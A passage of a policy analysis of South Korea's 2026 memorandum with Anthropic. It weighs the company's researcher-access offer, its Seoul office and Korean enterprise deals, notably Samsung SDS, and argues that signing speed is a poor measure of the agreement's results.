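Because the offer is for "up to" a certain number of researchers, Anthropic could keep its promise by admitting five. The announcement gives no start date and doesn't say how much usage researchers will get, though a serious evaluation can require many thousands of requests to a model. It is not yet established whether access has begun. The lab could settle this by publishing how many researchers have accounts. Otherwise, the first papers that credit Anthropic for access would be good evidence, but they might not appear until well into 2027.

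This offer is separate from the MOU, so it counts as the company's own contribution even if all 60 researchers are working. It may still be worth more to South Korea than some of the promises in the MOU, because Korean academics who know Claude well could check the institute's tests and would be free to say if they disagreed with them.

### The commercial record

The clearest result is one Anthropic produced itself, the opening of its Seoul office on 17 June. At the opening, Ciauri called South Korea one of the fastest-growing markets in the world and promised a Seoul team for sales, technical work, policy and operations, according to ZDNet Korea. The policy staff should matter most to the ministry, because its officials would call them.

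Naver and LG CNS were already among Anthropic's large Korean customers. *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (Nam, 2026) describes Naver's use of Claude Code as the largest by a company in Asia. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, was introducing Claude to employees across Samsung Electronics.

Samsung SDS has since gone furthest. On 24 July its chief executive, Lee June-hee, signed a strategic partnership with Amodei at an AI summit in San Francisco, with President Lee present. *삼성SDS·앤트로픽, 전략적 파트너십…'클로드' 기반 엔터프라이즈 AI 사업 확대* (최, 2026) calls Samsung SDS the first Korean company to go into business with Anthropic, but SK Telecom's 2023 investment, which came with plans for a joint model, seems to contradict this. In September Samsung SDS became the first Korean company to reach "Select" status among Anthropic's partners, which requires certified expertise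 and experience of installing Claude for customers. *Samsung SDS joins Anthropic's Claude Partner Network as Select-tier partner* (Lee, 2026) reported that by then it was providing Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies.

Crediting the MOU with these sales would be a mistake. Anthropic announced the Naver, LG CNS and Samsung Electronics deals the day before the signing, and some smaller Korean customers had been using Claude for years. A customer might have acted early because it expected the MOU, but no company is known to have said so. Programmers also have little reason to consider a ministry's agreement when choosing between coding tools.

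Later growth is harder to assess because it did come after the MOU, but Anthropic was also growing very quickly everywhere. Ciauri said in June that the company's revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion a few weeks before the opening, presumably at annual rates, and that South Korea would likely follow a similar path. Korean sales could therefore have increased fivefold in half a year without any help from the ministry. To argue that the MOU increased sales, someone would have to show that they grew faster than in a similar country without one, or find customers who say that it changed their minds.

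The Samsung SDS partnership is the most likely exception. A president's presence at a signing can speed up a deal, and both companies had reason to have one ready for the visit. But Samsung SDS was already a large user in June. If the government helped, it was probably through the president's trip rather than the MOU on safety and cybersecurity.

Samsung SDS also plans to sell Claude-based services to public bodies, which will make the last row of the table harder to mark. If a ministry bought such a service next year through an ordinary tender, that would be public-sector use of Claude, but it would count as a result of the MOU only if the agreement had influenced the purchase, for instance because the buyer relied on the Korean institute's safety tests.

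Anthropic's sales have probably strengthened the ministry's bargaining position since June, because a company with 70,000 users at Samsung has more to lose from a quarrel with Seoul than one with a few thousand programmers as users. The Samsung users are also a good reason to get the Korean-language tests done.

### Why a quick signature is a poor measure

The ministry announced its May meeting with Anthropic 56 days after the 16 March reports of early talks, and signed the MOU 94 days after those reports. That is quick for a government, and officials might want to present the speed as an achievement.

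The figures depend heavily on the starting date. 16 March is only when news of possible cooperation was circulating. The signature came 119 days after 19 February, when the ministry disclosed the New Delhi meeting. For some of that time, the ministry was not negotiating but waiting for Anthropic to appoint a country head and open an office.

A more serious problem is that the easiest way to sign quickly is to leave out whatever the parties would argue about. Deadlines, rights to publish test results and notice of software flaws all take time to negotiate, and none appears in the known terms. A ministry that spent another two months securing them would look slower by this measure but have a better agreement. Singapore signed later than South Korea, but after years of joint work.

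A more useful measure would be the number of days from the signature to the first published result. By 5 December, 170 days after the signature, no results from the tests of Claude had been published.
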